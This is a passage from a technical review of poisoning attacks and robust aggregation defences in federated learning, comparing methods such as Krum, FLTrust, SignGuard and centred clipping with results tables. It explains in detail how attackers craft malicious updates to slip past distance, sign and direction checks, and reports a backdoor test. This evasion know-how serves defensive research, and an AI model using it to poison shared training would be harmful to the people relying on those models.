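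A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the finding was close to a tautology, since the attack succeeds where the conditions behind the defences' proofs don't hold. That is a fair description of the theorems, but the attack's practical importance depends on how often those conditions hold. *A Little Is Enough* reports in its abstract that honest updates vary enough for the attack to work even on handwritten digits.

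Later tests gave less consistent results. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, repeated the attack with 20% attackers who knew the honest updates. On CIFAR-10, it lowered one network's accuracy by 34 percentage points under Bulyan but only 10 under Krum. On a dataset of shopping records, it raised Krum's accuracy by 16 points, which they attribute to a little noise steadying the training. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found almost no effect on handwritten digits. Under Multi-Krum, for example, the error rate rose from 2.13% to 2.34%. They used a smaller shift, 0.74 standard deviations, and about 17% of participants were attackers, but differences in the model and training settings probably mattered as well.

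### Attacks that use the whole distance limit

A distance limit must be loose enough to accept honest updates, so an attacker can deviate right up to that limit without being detected by it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr framed this as an optimisation problem. Their attacker starts from the honest average, picks a harmful direction and looks for the largest deviation that stays within a limit.

When the attacker doesn't know the server's rule, it uses the honest updates to decide how far its own update can deviate. One version of the attack keeps the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The other keeps the sum of its squared distances to all honest updates no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update, which usually keeps it closer to the centre.

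At r = 0.04, an attacker who knows g can send a vector that differs from g by √N, five times the length of g, and is still at a normal distance from honest updates. If the deviation points directly opposite to g, the attacker sends −4g. Its norm is 78% of a typical honest norm, so only a fairly strict lower limit on norms would exclude it. If 4 of 20 participants sent this vector, a plain average would stop making progress. Multi-Krum with m = 16 would keep all four attackers and only twelve honest participants, and return −0.25g.

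The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, 20% of whom attacked with knowledge of the honest updates. The losses are in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss under *A Little Is Enough* | Loss with limit on the largest distance | Loss with limit on the sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
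| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

The stricter limit worked better against Krum and Bulyan, which select updates by distance, while the looser one worked better against the trimmed mean. Hiding the honest updates from the attackers made little difference in most of these cases, because the attackers could estimate what they needed from their own data. When the attackers also knew that the server used Krum, 5% of participants were enough to reduce the model to random guessing.

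The attacks did less damage when the server drew only 10 of the 50 participants in each round, since many rounds then included few attackers. With the limit on the largest distance, the loss under the trimmed mean fell from 41.6 to 9.4 points, but under Bulyan it was still 28.4 points.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concluded that proofs of convergence offer little protection for neural networks, whose error functions have many poor local minima. In their experiments, the attacked models converged, but to bad solutions. Zhao, Shi and colleagues study this type of attack in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (2026), where malicious updates adapt to the boundary of the region a defence trusts.

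### Effects that build up over rounds

Most of these attacks use the most damaging vector for the current round, which can undo damage from the previous round. Xie, Fang and Gong measured this by counting how many entries of a malicious update changed sign between consecutive rounds. They trained on handwritten digits, aggregated updates with a trimmed mean, and added one fake participant for every five genuine ones.

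One earlier attack pushes each round's result away from the direction it would otherwise have taken. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the signs in the malicious update changed per round, and the model's error rate was high. Later in training, more than 40% changed per round, and the model recovered. The signs probably changed more often because the attack opposes the honest average, which itself changes direction more often as training converges.

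A simple model shows how much these changes matter. If a parameter receives 1,000 pushes of one unit each in the same direction, it moves by 1,000 units. If each push instead has a 10% chance of reversing direction from the previous round, the parameter typically moves about 95 units in total, and with a 40% chance, about 39.

Xie, Fang and Gong's attack, PoisonedFL, keeps pushing the model in one randomly chosen direction throughout training. It pushes less hard when changes in the global model suggest that the server is filtering it out. The attackers don't need to know anything about honest participants' data or updates, or which defence the server uses. The table gives error rates on handwritten digits with 1,200 genuine and 240 fake participants, of whom the server drew 10% per round.

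| Rule | No attack | Strongest of seven earlier attacks | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.1% | 97.9% | 90.0% |
| Clipping to the average honest norm | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of about 90%. The four robust rules look fairly safe against the seven earlier attacks, even though five of those attacks had access to every genuine update. The random direction has no particular relation to g, so the attack does not depend on a negative inner product in any one round. It works because a network generally stops being accurate once its parameters have moved far enough in almost any direction.

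Clipping limits how far the attackers can move the model in one round, but these movements can add up over thousands of rounds. Filtering has the same weakness unless it removes nearly all the malicious updates. The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports that Multi-Krum rejected about two thirds of PoisonedFL's updates on the shopping records, yet the model's error rate rose from 11% to 74%.

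## Checks on direction and on behaviour over many rounds

A flip reverses an update's direction without changing its length, so a server that knew the direction of the honest average g could detect the flip from the sign of the update's dot product with g. The server can estimate that direction from a little data of its own, look for traces of a reversal in the signs of the update's entries, or track each participant over many rounds until most of the sampling noise averages out.

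### A small dataset that the server trusts

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset, typically of 100 examples, which they call the root dataset. Each round then works as follows:

1. The server trains the current global model on the root dataset, as a participant would, and obtains its own update u₀.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between u₀ and each participant's update uᵢ. This number becomes the update's weight wᵢ, except that negative values become zero.
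3. It rescales every update to the length of u₀.
4. It takes the weighted average of the rescaled updates.

In symbols, the combined update is

F = Σ wᵢ (||u₀|| / ||uᵢ||) uᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Every update given nonzero weight has a positive dot product with u₀, so F does too, regardless of what the attackers send or how many there are. Rules that compare participants only with each other cannot guarantee this. FLTrust withstood the attacks that Cao and colleagues tried on handwritten digits, even when 90% of participants were malicious.

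The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with 20 attackers among 100 participants whose data differed moderately. The first three rows are error rates.

| | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16% | 54% | 24% | 18% |
| Attack designed against the trimmed mean | 81% | 51% | 72% | 20% |
| Attack designed against FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 20% |
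| Success of an enlarged backdoor | 100% | 7% | 96% | 2% |

Both the cut-off at zero and the rescaling matter. On digits, FLTrust without rescaling failed only against the enlarged backdoor updates, which raised the error rate to 94%. Without the cut-off, the error rate was 90% or more under every attack and 28% with no attack, probably because positive and negative weights partly cancel in the sum by which the server divides, which can make the step far too large. The server also needs the participants' updates, since training on the root dataset alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

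FLTrust depends on how well u₀ represents g. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. On CIFAR-10, where an unbiased share is 10%, the attack designed against FLTrust produced an error rate of 27% at a 40% share and 68% at a 60% share. At 80%, the model did no better than guessing even without an attack. Poisoned root data could be just as harmful, so the server's owner has to control where the data come from. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such data.

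Random noise in u₀ can also make the sign of the cosine similarity unreliable. Suppose r = 0.04 and u₀ is as noisy as a participant's update. An honest update then has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with u₀. If the noise spreads evenly over 10,000 directions, the similarity varies by about 0.01, so its sign is reliable. If the noise spreads evenly over only 100 directions, the similarity varies by about 0.1, and the server ignores about 35% of honest updates and accepts about 35% of flipped ones.

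An attacker who knew u₀ could exploit the noise. If u₀ = g + e₀, where e₀ is the server's random deviation, then the vector −g + e₀ points against g, yet its cosine similarity with u₀ is (1 − r)/(1 + r), or 0.92. This gives it 24 times the weight of an honest update. If 20% of participants sent it, the combined update would be about −0.7g plus most of e₀. The server can prevent this by keeping u₀ secret. Cao and colleagues designed an attack that assumed knowledge of u₀, and it still failed, perhaps because r was larger in their experiments. They accept that stronger attacks may exist.

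PoisonedFL, which keeps pushing the model in one random direction, needs no such knowledge. Xie and colleagues report that it raised the error rate under all eight defences they tested, including FLTrust, by at least 15 percentage points on each of five datasets. A random direction has a positive cosine similarity with u₀ about half the time, so some malicious updates keep passing the check.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, turn suspicious updates towards a reference direction instead of discarding them. Their basic method replaces u with

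(1 − λ)u + λ||u|| × (unit vector in the reference direction), where λ = c(1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between u and the reference, and c is a setting between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, an honest update that points exactly along the reference doesn't change, while an exactly reversed one keeps its length but is turned to point along the reference. The version for systems under attack takes its reference from a vetted root dataset. The quality of that dataset matters even more here because, when honest updates are almost perpendicular to the reference, nearly half of each corrected update comes from the server, and the server's random error doesn't average out across participants.

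### Counting positive and negative entries

SignGuard, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, proposed, needs no data on the server. It applies two filters and averages the updates that pass both:

1. The server finds the median norm M and keeps updates with norms between 0.1M and 3M.
2. It picks 10% of the parameters at random and computes what shares of each update's entries are positive, negative and zero.
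3. A clustering algorithm called Mean-Shift groups updates with similar shares, and the server keeps the largest group.
4. The server clips the updates that passed both filters to norm M and averages them.

A sign flip swaps an update's shares of positive and negative entries. If 60% of an honest update's entries are positive and 40% negative, the flipped version has 40% positive and 60% negative, and the filter puts the two in different groups. If the shares are equal, the flip changes nothing that the filter measures. Small imbalances are easier to measure reliably in large networks. In a sample of 100,000 independent entries, chance changes a share by only about 0.16 percentage points, so a split of 51% to 49% could in principle be enough to detect a flip. However, honest participants' shares may differ from one another by more than that.

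The sign filter works better against *A Little Is Enough*, which shifts every parameter by a fraction of a standard deviation. At r = 0.04, with signal and noise spread evenly, each entry of g is 0.2 standard deviations above or below zero. If the attackers add 0.3 standard deviations to every entry, all their entries become positive, while about half of the entries in an honest update are positive.

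Xu and colleagues' experiments show the same strengths and weaknesses. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with IID data and 10 attackers among 50 participants. The table gives the best accuracy at any point in training, which makes every method look better. In the last row, the clustering also uses each update's cosine similarity with an estimate of the correct direction, such as the previous round's combined update.

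| Rule | No attack | Added noise | Plain flip | *A Little Is Enough* | Limit on the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 46.3% | 79.6% | 55.9% | 23.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 93.1% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 42.6% | 21.2% |
| SignGuard | 93.0% | 92.5% | 88.6% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| SignGuard with cosine similarity | 93.2% | 91.4% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The plain flip was SignGuard's worst case because ResNet-18's updates have almost equal shares of positive and negative values. The filters kept 39% of the flipped updates and 69% of the honest ones. That cut the attackers' share of the average from 20% to about 12%, so by the averaging formula, training kept 75% of its normal progress instead of 60%. With cosine similarity added, 10% of the flipped updates passed. Multi-Krum did about as well against the flip, but it was given the exact number of attackers.

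Signs contain no information about length, so SignGuard also needs its norm checks. When attackers flipped their updates and scaled them up by a factor of 100, the model's accuracy was 25% with clustering alone and 93% with both clustering and clipping.

An attacker who knows about the sign filter can flip many signs without changing the shares of positive and negative entries. For example, if 60% of an update's entries are positive and 40% are negative, the attacker can flip all the negative entries and two thirds of the positive ones. The shares stay at 60% and 40%, but 80% of the entries now have the wrong sign. If all entries are about the same size, the cosine similarity with the original update is about −0.6.

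*Enhanced model poisoning attack and multi-strategy defense in federated learning* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents ScaleSign, an attack designed against SignGuard. ScaleSign adjusts the sign shares of malicious updates and raises their cosine similarity until they look closer to the correct direction than honest updates do, while barely changing their lengths. Its success rate against SignGuard reached 98.23%. The paper also proposes MSGuard, a defence that combines sign shares and cosine similarity with spectral methods, which look for the directions in which the updates vary most. Under ScaleSign, MSGuard improved on SignGuard's accuracy by up to 41.78%. Both figures are best cases, and the same people designed the attack and the defence, so MSGuard still needs tests against attackers who have studied it.

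### Why bias accumulates faster than noise

Each check so far applies to one round at a time. A server can separate honest from malicious participants much more clearly by adding up each participant's updates over T rounds.

Suppose that g stays the same for T rounds. The sums of two honest participants' updates differ only by noise, and their expected squared distance is 2TN. If one of the two flips every update, the sums also differ by 2Tg, and the expected squared distance becomes

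4T²G + 2TN

The distance due to noise grows as √T, while the distance due to the flip grows as T. The ratio of a flipped participant's squared distance to an honest one's is 1 + 2Tr, so watching for T rounds has the same effect on this ratio as multiplying r by T. At r = 0.04, a flipped participant is 4% farther away than an honest one after one round, but twice as far after 38 rounds.

The table gives the typical distance between an attacker's sum and an honest participant's, divided by the typical distance between two honest sums. The last column assumes that the attackers know g and add the same 0.3 standard deviations to every parameter in every round.

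| Rounds | Flip, r = 0.04 | Flip, r = 0.01 | Constant shift of 0.3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

After one round, the constant shift appears less suspicious than the honest updates, but after 100 rounds it is easy to detect. In real training, g changes direction as the model changes, so the gap for flipped updates grows more slowly than in the table.

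### The accumulated-distance safeguard

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a defence called SafeguardSGD. The server keeps a running sum of each participant's gradients and looks for a participant whose sum lies close to those of more than half the others. It uses that sum as the centre and removes anyone whose sum lies too far from it. The permitted distance grows with the square root of the length of the time window, as does the accumulated noise in honest participants' gradients. The server then takes a plain average of the remaining participants' gradients. The full version uses two windows, which in the experiments lasted one epoch (one pass through the training data) and six epochs.

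They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 4 attackers among 10 participants and batches of 10 images. When the attackers flipped their gradients, the safeguard caught all four within 150 iterations. By then, honest participants' sums were at most 6.9 from the centre, while the attackers' could be more than 11 from it. If g had stayed constant, this gap would imply an r of about 0.005. At that value, a flip increases the distance in a single round by only 0.5%, which few single-round checks could detect.

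The model reached 92% accuracy, the same as training without the attackers. A plain average of all ten participants reached 81.4%, the geometric median 59.7% and Krum 57.0%. Krum is not designed for four attackers among ten, but it still reached only 70.9% with three. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that Krum and the geometric median did no better here than no defence. Their version of the geometric median applies a single participant's gradient, as Krum does, so both lose the benefit of averaging.

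The safeguard also caught every attacker who used *A Little Is Enough*. After 100 iterations, honest participants' sums were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while each attacker's sum was at least 12.5 from any honest participant's.

To evade the safeguard, attackers have to weaken their attack. Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that flipped gradients shrunk to 0.6 of their length never triggered the safeguard, while at 0.7 the safeguard caught between none and all four of the attackers, depending on the run. Because no one was removed at 0.6, the server took a plain average and, by the averaging formula, training kept 36% of its normal progress. Accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10, but from 68% to 60% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Under the same attack, Krum's accuracy was 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and close to random guessing on CIFAR-100.

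### Momentum and centred clipping

Participants can do the averaging over time themselves. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, have each participant send its momentum, a running average of its gradients:

m(t) = (1 − β)u(t) + βm(t − 1)

With setting β, the average reaches back roughly 1/(1 − β) rounds. If g changes slowly, averaging preserves the signal and multiplies the squared length of the noise by (1 − β)/(1 + β). With β = 0.9, r therefore rises about 19-fold, from 0.04 to 0.76, and a flip multiplies the squared distance by 2.5 instead of 1.08. With β = 0.99, r rises to about 8. Attackers can still send any vector, but honest vectors now lie so close together that a harmful one is hard to pass off as honest.

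Karimireddy and colleagues combine this with centred clipping. Ordinary norm clipping limits an update's distance from zero, whereas centred clipping limits its distance from a reference v, normally the previous round's combined momentum:

F = v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/||mᵢ − v||)

In the earlier example, the four honest updates average (3, 4). Suppose the fifth participant sends (−3, −4), with v = (3, 4) and τ = 2.5. The honest updates are each 1.4 from v, so clipping doesn't affect them. The flipped update is 10 from v, and the server shortens that difference to 2.5. The result is (2.7, 3.6), which is 90% of the honest average, compared with 60% under plain averaging or norm clipping. The method's weak point is v, because each attacker can move the result by up to τ/n per round, and the result becomes the next round's v. The method therefore relies on honest participants to pull v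 back.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some use of history is necessary. If a rule treats each round separately, attackers can hide a small bias in the sampling noise every round. For some problems, the model's final error then stays at least proportional to bN, however long training lasts. This applies to Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean, and also to SignGuard if it uses only the current round's updates. With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the bound on the average squared gradient instead shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to

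√((N/T)(1/n + b))

With 20 participants and b = 10%, reaching the same bound takes about three times as many rounds as it would without attackers. This estimate leaves out the constants, which are large. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% attackers and contains a factor of 4,000.

The experiments were more encouraging than the constants. With 25 participants training on CIFAR-10, momentum generally improved every robust rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all tests. Against 5 attackers using *A Little Is Enough*, centred clipping's results were very close to those of training without an attack.

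Centred clipping also avoids a fault that Krum and medians have even when there are no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Models trained with Krum or either kind of median learned only the two most common digits, because these methods treated gradients from rarer digits as outliers. The model trained with centred clipping learned the other digits too.

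### Attackers who change their behaviour

A check that accumulates gradients over a long period can miss a short attack. An earlier method summed gradients over the entire run, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues defeated it by having attackers behave honestly for most of training and then send −5 times their gradients for five consecutive epochs. Over the whole run, the attackers' total deviation was no larger than an honest participant's, but a single epoch of the attack early in training was enough to make the model diverge. SafeguardSGD uses shorter windows to address this problem.

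Other checks test whether a participant's updates are consistent from round to round. FLDetector, one of the defences in Xie and colleagues' tests, expects consistency from an honest participant, which computes all its updates from the same local data, but not from one that invents them. PoisonedFL passes this test because its updates are also consistent. Xie and colleagues then tried to detect fake participants by their unchanging pattern of signs, but the attackers could avoid detection by reversing a small random portion of the signs each round.

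Those reversals should help much less against accumulated sums. If 10% of the signs change at random each round, 80% of the constant push remains on average, and its sum still grows in proportion to T. However, the server drew only 10% of participants per round in these tests, so a window of 100 rounds would contain about ten updates from each participant.

Every method that tracks individual participants assumes that the attackers' identities stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues say their impossibility result applies to all algorithms, including those with memory, if a different group can be malicious in every round. They suggest registering participants in advance to stop attackers from changing identities. SafeguardSGD can readmit everyone it has removed at the end of each long window, so repaired machines can return and the method can tolerate changes in the attackers' identities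 between windows. Karimireddy and colleagues object that permanent removal is risky and that resets make the method sensitive to the choice of window.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) studied what happens when the set of faulty participants changes only occasionally. A drawback of momentum in this setting is that a participant's old gradients still affect it after the participant recovers. At β = 0.99, they make up 37% of its momentum after 100 honest rounds. In theory, momentum needs a memory of about √T rounds for a run of T rounds, and SafeguardSGD needs about T^(5/8). With T = 10,000, these are roughly 100 and 316 rounds, ignoring constants.

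Their own method, DynaBRO, needs a memory of only about log T rounds on average. Its core is an estimate that is cheap in most rounds and very accurate in a few:

1. The server draws a number J, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Honest participants compute gradients on batches of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J examples, and the server applies a robust rule to each batch size separately.
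3. The server takes the result for one example and adds 2^J times the difference between the results for the two larger batches.

Large values of J are rare, but the factor 2^J compensates exactly, so in expectation the differences add up to the result for the largest permitted batch. Honest noise is small in a batch that size, which makes it hard for attackers to pass off their changes as noise. Another filter protects against changes in the set of attackers while the server is collecting a large batch. Dorfman and colleagues proved that DynaBRO learns almost as fast as methods for fixed attackers if this set changes in no more than about √T of T rounds, for example about 100 out of 10,000. The proof assumes IID data and a strict limit on the noise.

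### Participants without a history

Sums and momentum also need each participant to return often, because they depend on how many updates a participant has sent rather than how many rounds have passed. At r = 0.04, a flipped participant must send about 38 updates before its sum is twice as far away as an honest participant's. If the server draws 10% of participants per round, this takes about 380 rounds. In a network of millions of phones, most participants would never send that many updates, and a phone that returns after a long absence has momentum from a model that has since changed.

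The server takes part in every round, so it can still use the history of the global model. Even when every participant is new, centred clipping can use the previous combined update as its reference, and SignGuard can use it to estimate the correct direction. But new participants send gradients with all the sampling noise that momentum would otherwise reduce, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. FLTrust needs no history, so it is better suited to systems whose participants keep changing, provided that the server can collect clean data resembling the participants' data.

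## Honest participants whose data differ

Momentum and running sums average out an honest participant's random errors, but not the effects of unusual data. Suppose that each honest update consists of g, a lasting deviation that comes from the participant's own data, and a random deviation from sampling. Let H be the expected squared length of the lasting part and N that of the random part. The expected squared distance between two honest updates is then 2H + 2N, and between an honest and a flipped one it is 4G + 2H + 2N. The ratio of the two is

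1 + 2G/(H + N)

Adding up updates over T rounds multiplies both G and H by T² but N only by T, so the ratio rises towards 1 + 2G/H but never exceeds it. If lasting deviations are typically five times as long as g, the squared distance to a flipped participant is never more than 8% above normal. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes this problem as a gap in similarity between honest gradients, which attackers can exploit to pass as honest.

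### What drives honest updates apart

Suppose a model has one parameter w, and two honest participants have the errors (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2. The best shared value is w = 0, where g is zero. With a step size of 0.1, one local step from there produces the updates 0.1 and −0.1, while fifty local steps produce 0.99 and −0.99. Each honest update is the other with its sign flipped. Extra local steps make both updates larger, but their average stays at zero.

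Differences in dataset size also change the length of updates. In the 2019 experiment by Li, Cheng and colleagues, each participant was one of 3,500 people who had written characters by hand. Participants had an average of 229 examples, with a standard deviation of about 90, and each made 20 passes over their own data in batches of 16. A writer with 139 examples therefore took about 175 local steps, and one with 319 took about 400. If all the steps had the same length and direction, the second writer's update would be 2.3 times as long as the first's. A norm limit of twice the typical length would allow for most of that difference, but it would also accept a sign-flipped update that had been doubled.

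### One example, two limits

Suppose seven honest participants and two attackers train a model with two parameters. The server measures each update's distance from the coordinate-wise median, which is (3, 0). One honest participant has a very large dataset and another has unusual data. Each attacker computes an honest update and flips its sign.

| Participant | Update | Distance from (3, 0) | Limit of 3 | Limit of 7.5 |
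|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five typical honest participants | (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1), (2, 0), (4, 0) | 0 to 1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Honest, large dataset | (10, 0) | 7 | False alarm | Accepted |
| Honest, unusual data | (0, 4) | 5 | False alarm | Accepted |
| Attacker | (−1, 0) | 4 | Rejected | Missed |
| Attacker | (−3, −1) | 6.1 | Rejected | Missed |

No limit separates the two groups. At 5.5, for example, the server makes one error of each kind. Under the strict limit, the model also learns nothing from the unusual participant. The five accepted updates average (3, 0), while the honest average is about (3.6, 0.6), and a count of rejected attackers doesn't show this difference.

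Rescaling all the updates to the same length would fix this example, because the large dataset affected only the length and the unusual data turned the update by only 90 degrees. It would not help the two participants who sent 0.99 and −0.99.

### The 2023 benchmark

Li, Ngai and Voigt measured the effect on image classifiers in 2023. For their non-IID tests, they divided the images so unevenly among 20 participants that some had no examples of certain classes. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits when each participant sends one gradient per round. In the attacked runs, five participants flip the sign of their gradients. ClippedClustering, the researchers' own rule, clips updates to the median of all past norms, splits them into two groups by cosine similarity and averages the larger group.

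| Rule | IID, no attack | IID, flip | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97.1% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| Krum | 96.0% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 66.4% |
| Geometric median | 96.0% | 95.5% | 57.6% | 49.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 96.1% | 94.8% | 80.1% | 52.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.1% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 76.9% |
| Centred clipping | 97.1% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 82.7% |
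| ClippedClustering | 97.0% | 95.5% | 95.9% | 88.7% |

With IID data, sign-flipping had little effect, and no rule was much better than plain averaging. With non-IID data, Krum and both medians lost 16 to 38 points even without an attack. The trimmed mean lost almost nothing, probably because the researchers set the number of trimmed values to match the number of attackers, which was zero in that test.

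Colour photographs were harder. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with no attackers, Krum and the coordinate-wise median did no better than guessing, while the plain average reached 81% accuracy. Under sign flipping, ClippedClustering reached 52% and every other rule stayed below 27%. These results are old and come from small networks, but more recent work has found similar problems. *FedFG* (2026) reports that uneven data made attacks more damaging on handwritten digits, and that rules which treat each parameter separately became unstable under sign flipping as the attackers' contribution grew.

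### Why a later study found flips easy

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, reached a more cheerful conclusion about flips with equally uneven data. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 participants and drew ten per round, with two attackers. Their own rule rests on the idea that honest updates, added up over time, mostly stay within a small number of directions:

1. The server keeps the last 50 combined updates and finds the main directions in which they vary.
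2. It projects each new update onto those directions and uses Krum's scores to select several updates there.
3. It discards any selected update with too large a component outside those directions, and averages the rest.

The next table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds, which is lower than final accuracy.

| Rule | No attack | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 52.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 49.1% |
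| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 43.6% |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 49.7% |
| Bulyan | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% |

None of these rules lost more than about six points to the flip. A method that clusters updates after a similar projection did collapse, from 47% to 20%. SpectralKrum itself was not clearly better than Multi-Krum, and it took 1.3 seconds per round against 8 milliseconds. Tripathi and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they report that it did badly when attackers trained on swapped labels. They also give no figures for a plain average, so it isn't clear how much harm the flips would have done with no defence. (They define the attack as the negated update but elsewhere call it high-norm, so they may have enlarged it.)

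Krum's results in the table help reconcile this study with those in which Krum failed. Its accuracy was very low, but the attack barely changed it. Accuracy was probably low because Krum applies one participant's update per round, and with data this uneven no single participant represents the others. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, did almost twice as well.

The 2019 experiment fits this reading. Krum did badly when 30% of participants were attackers who negated their whole models, which produces updates very far from honest ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues attributed this to the bias from selecting a single update. Their own detector, a neural network trained in advance on earlier model weights, discarded suspicious models and did almost as well as FedAvg did without attackers, so the attackers were easy to find, and Krum probably excluded them too.

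The trimmed mean also failed in 2019, probably for a different reason. Negating the model puts all six attackers on the same side of the honest values for most weights. Trimming then also removes six honest values at the other end, and each weight shrinks a little towards zero in every round. This bias grows with the spread of the honest models, and 20 passes over each writer's own data would have spread them widely. Tripathi and colleagues' participants made only one or two passes, and 20% of them attacked.

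### Aircraft engines with different faults

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues tested flips on a more practical task in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (August 2026). Airlines want to predict how many flights an engine has left before it fails, but they may not want to share sensor data with competitors. The study had four participants, each with 50 simulated engines from a NASA dataset. Participants 1 and 2 had engines with only compressor faults, while participants 3 and 4 had engines with compressor and fan faults. They trained a network of 30,018 parameters for 50 rounds, with two local passes per round.

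Participant 3 attacked by multiplying its honest update by −2 or −10. In another test, participants 3 and 4 both multiplied theirs by −10. The researchers repeated the tests with six participants, three for each set of faults. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) prediction error in flight cycles, averaged over five random seeds.

| Participants and attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median | Krum |
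|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, no attack | 16.59 | 16.72 | 16.72 | 18.65 |
| 4, one attacker at −2 | 73.60 | 25.26 | 25.26 | 23.81 |
| 4, one attacker at −10 | 84.03 | 25.76 | 25.76 | 23.81 |
| 4, two attackers at −10 | 84.03 | 84.03 | 84.03 | 23.97 |
| 6, no attack | 16.50 | 16.65 | 16.36 | 18.37 |
| 6, one attacker at −2 | 36.38 | 19.36 | 18.72 | 19.23 |
| 6, one attacker at −10 | 84.00 | 19.54 | 18.62 | 19.23 |
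| 6, two attackers at −10 | 84.03 | 84.02 | 37.27 | 20.56 |

With four participants, the trimmed mean and the median are the same rule, because both average the two middle values. Krum was the only rule to withstand two attackers in both settings. It had no clear advantage against one attacker. With four participants, the defended errors varied between seeds by 9 or 10 cycles, and with six, the median did slightly better. On harder data with six flight conditions, Krum's error under a single attacker was 31.54, compared with 30.12 to 31.11 for the trimmed mean.

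Models that the four participants each trained alone had an average error of 17.92, and Krum did worse than that even with no attack. The reported figures are also optimistic, because the researchers used the test data to pick the best of the 50 rounds.

Mitra and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made the model overlook an imminent failure when one temperature reading was unusually low. The backdoor worked 94.9% of the time under plain averaging, 49.8% under the trimmed mean and 6.4% under Krum. The prediction error under plain averaging was 16.86, almost the same as without an attack.

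### Why Krum's error did not depend on the multiplier

Krum's errors were identical at −2 and −10. The study attributes this to geometry, reasoning that scaling an update doesn't change its direction and so leaves the ranking the same, but Krum uses Euclidean distance, which does change with scale. By the distance formula for IID updates, the expected squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one is 9G + 5N at −2 and 121G + 101N at −10. The identical errors show that the multiplier never changed which update Krum selected, at least up to the best round of each run, and that the selected update was always honest, since a malicious one would have had a different effect at −10 than at −2.

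The reason is the small number of participants. With n = 4 and f = 1, each score is just the squared distance to the nearest neighbour. The two participants closest together therefore always tie for the lowest score, and a distant attacker has no influence on it. If the software picks whichever of the two comes first in its list, as such code often does, it can never choose participant 4 once participant 3 is ruled out. The model would then learn only from engines with compressor faults, which would explain why Krum's error rose from 18.65 to 23.81 although it rejected the attacker. This is a conjecture, but the test with two attackers supports it. The only honest participants in that test had compressor faults, and the error was almost the same, at 23.97.

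That test also casts doubt on the study's explanation of why Krum's results varied. With one attacker, four seeds gave errors near 19 and the fifth gave about 41. Mitra and colleagues suggest that Krum sometimes selected a participant with one set of faults and sometimes a participant with the other set. With two attackers there was no such choice, yet the standard deviation was almost the same, at 9.92 compared with 10.01 for one attacker.

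Krum's original guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which four participants with f = 1 do not meet, a limitation acknowledged in the study. This matters in practice because the two attackers could have exploited it by sending the same vector. The distance between them would then have been zero, and Krum would have tied them for the lowest score in every round. Instead, each multiplied its own update by −10, which put them ten times as far apart as they would have been if honest. Six participants with f = 1 meet the condition, but six with f = 2 do not.

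### Why the plain average collapsed

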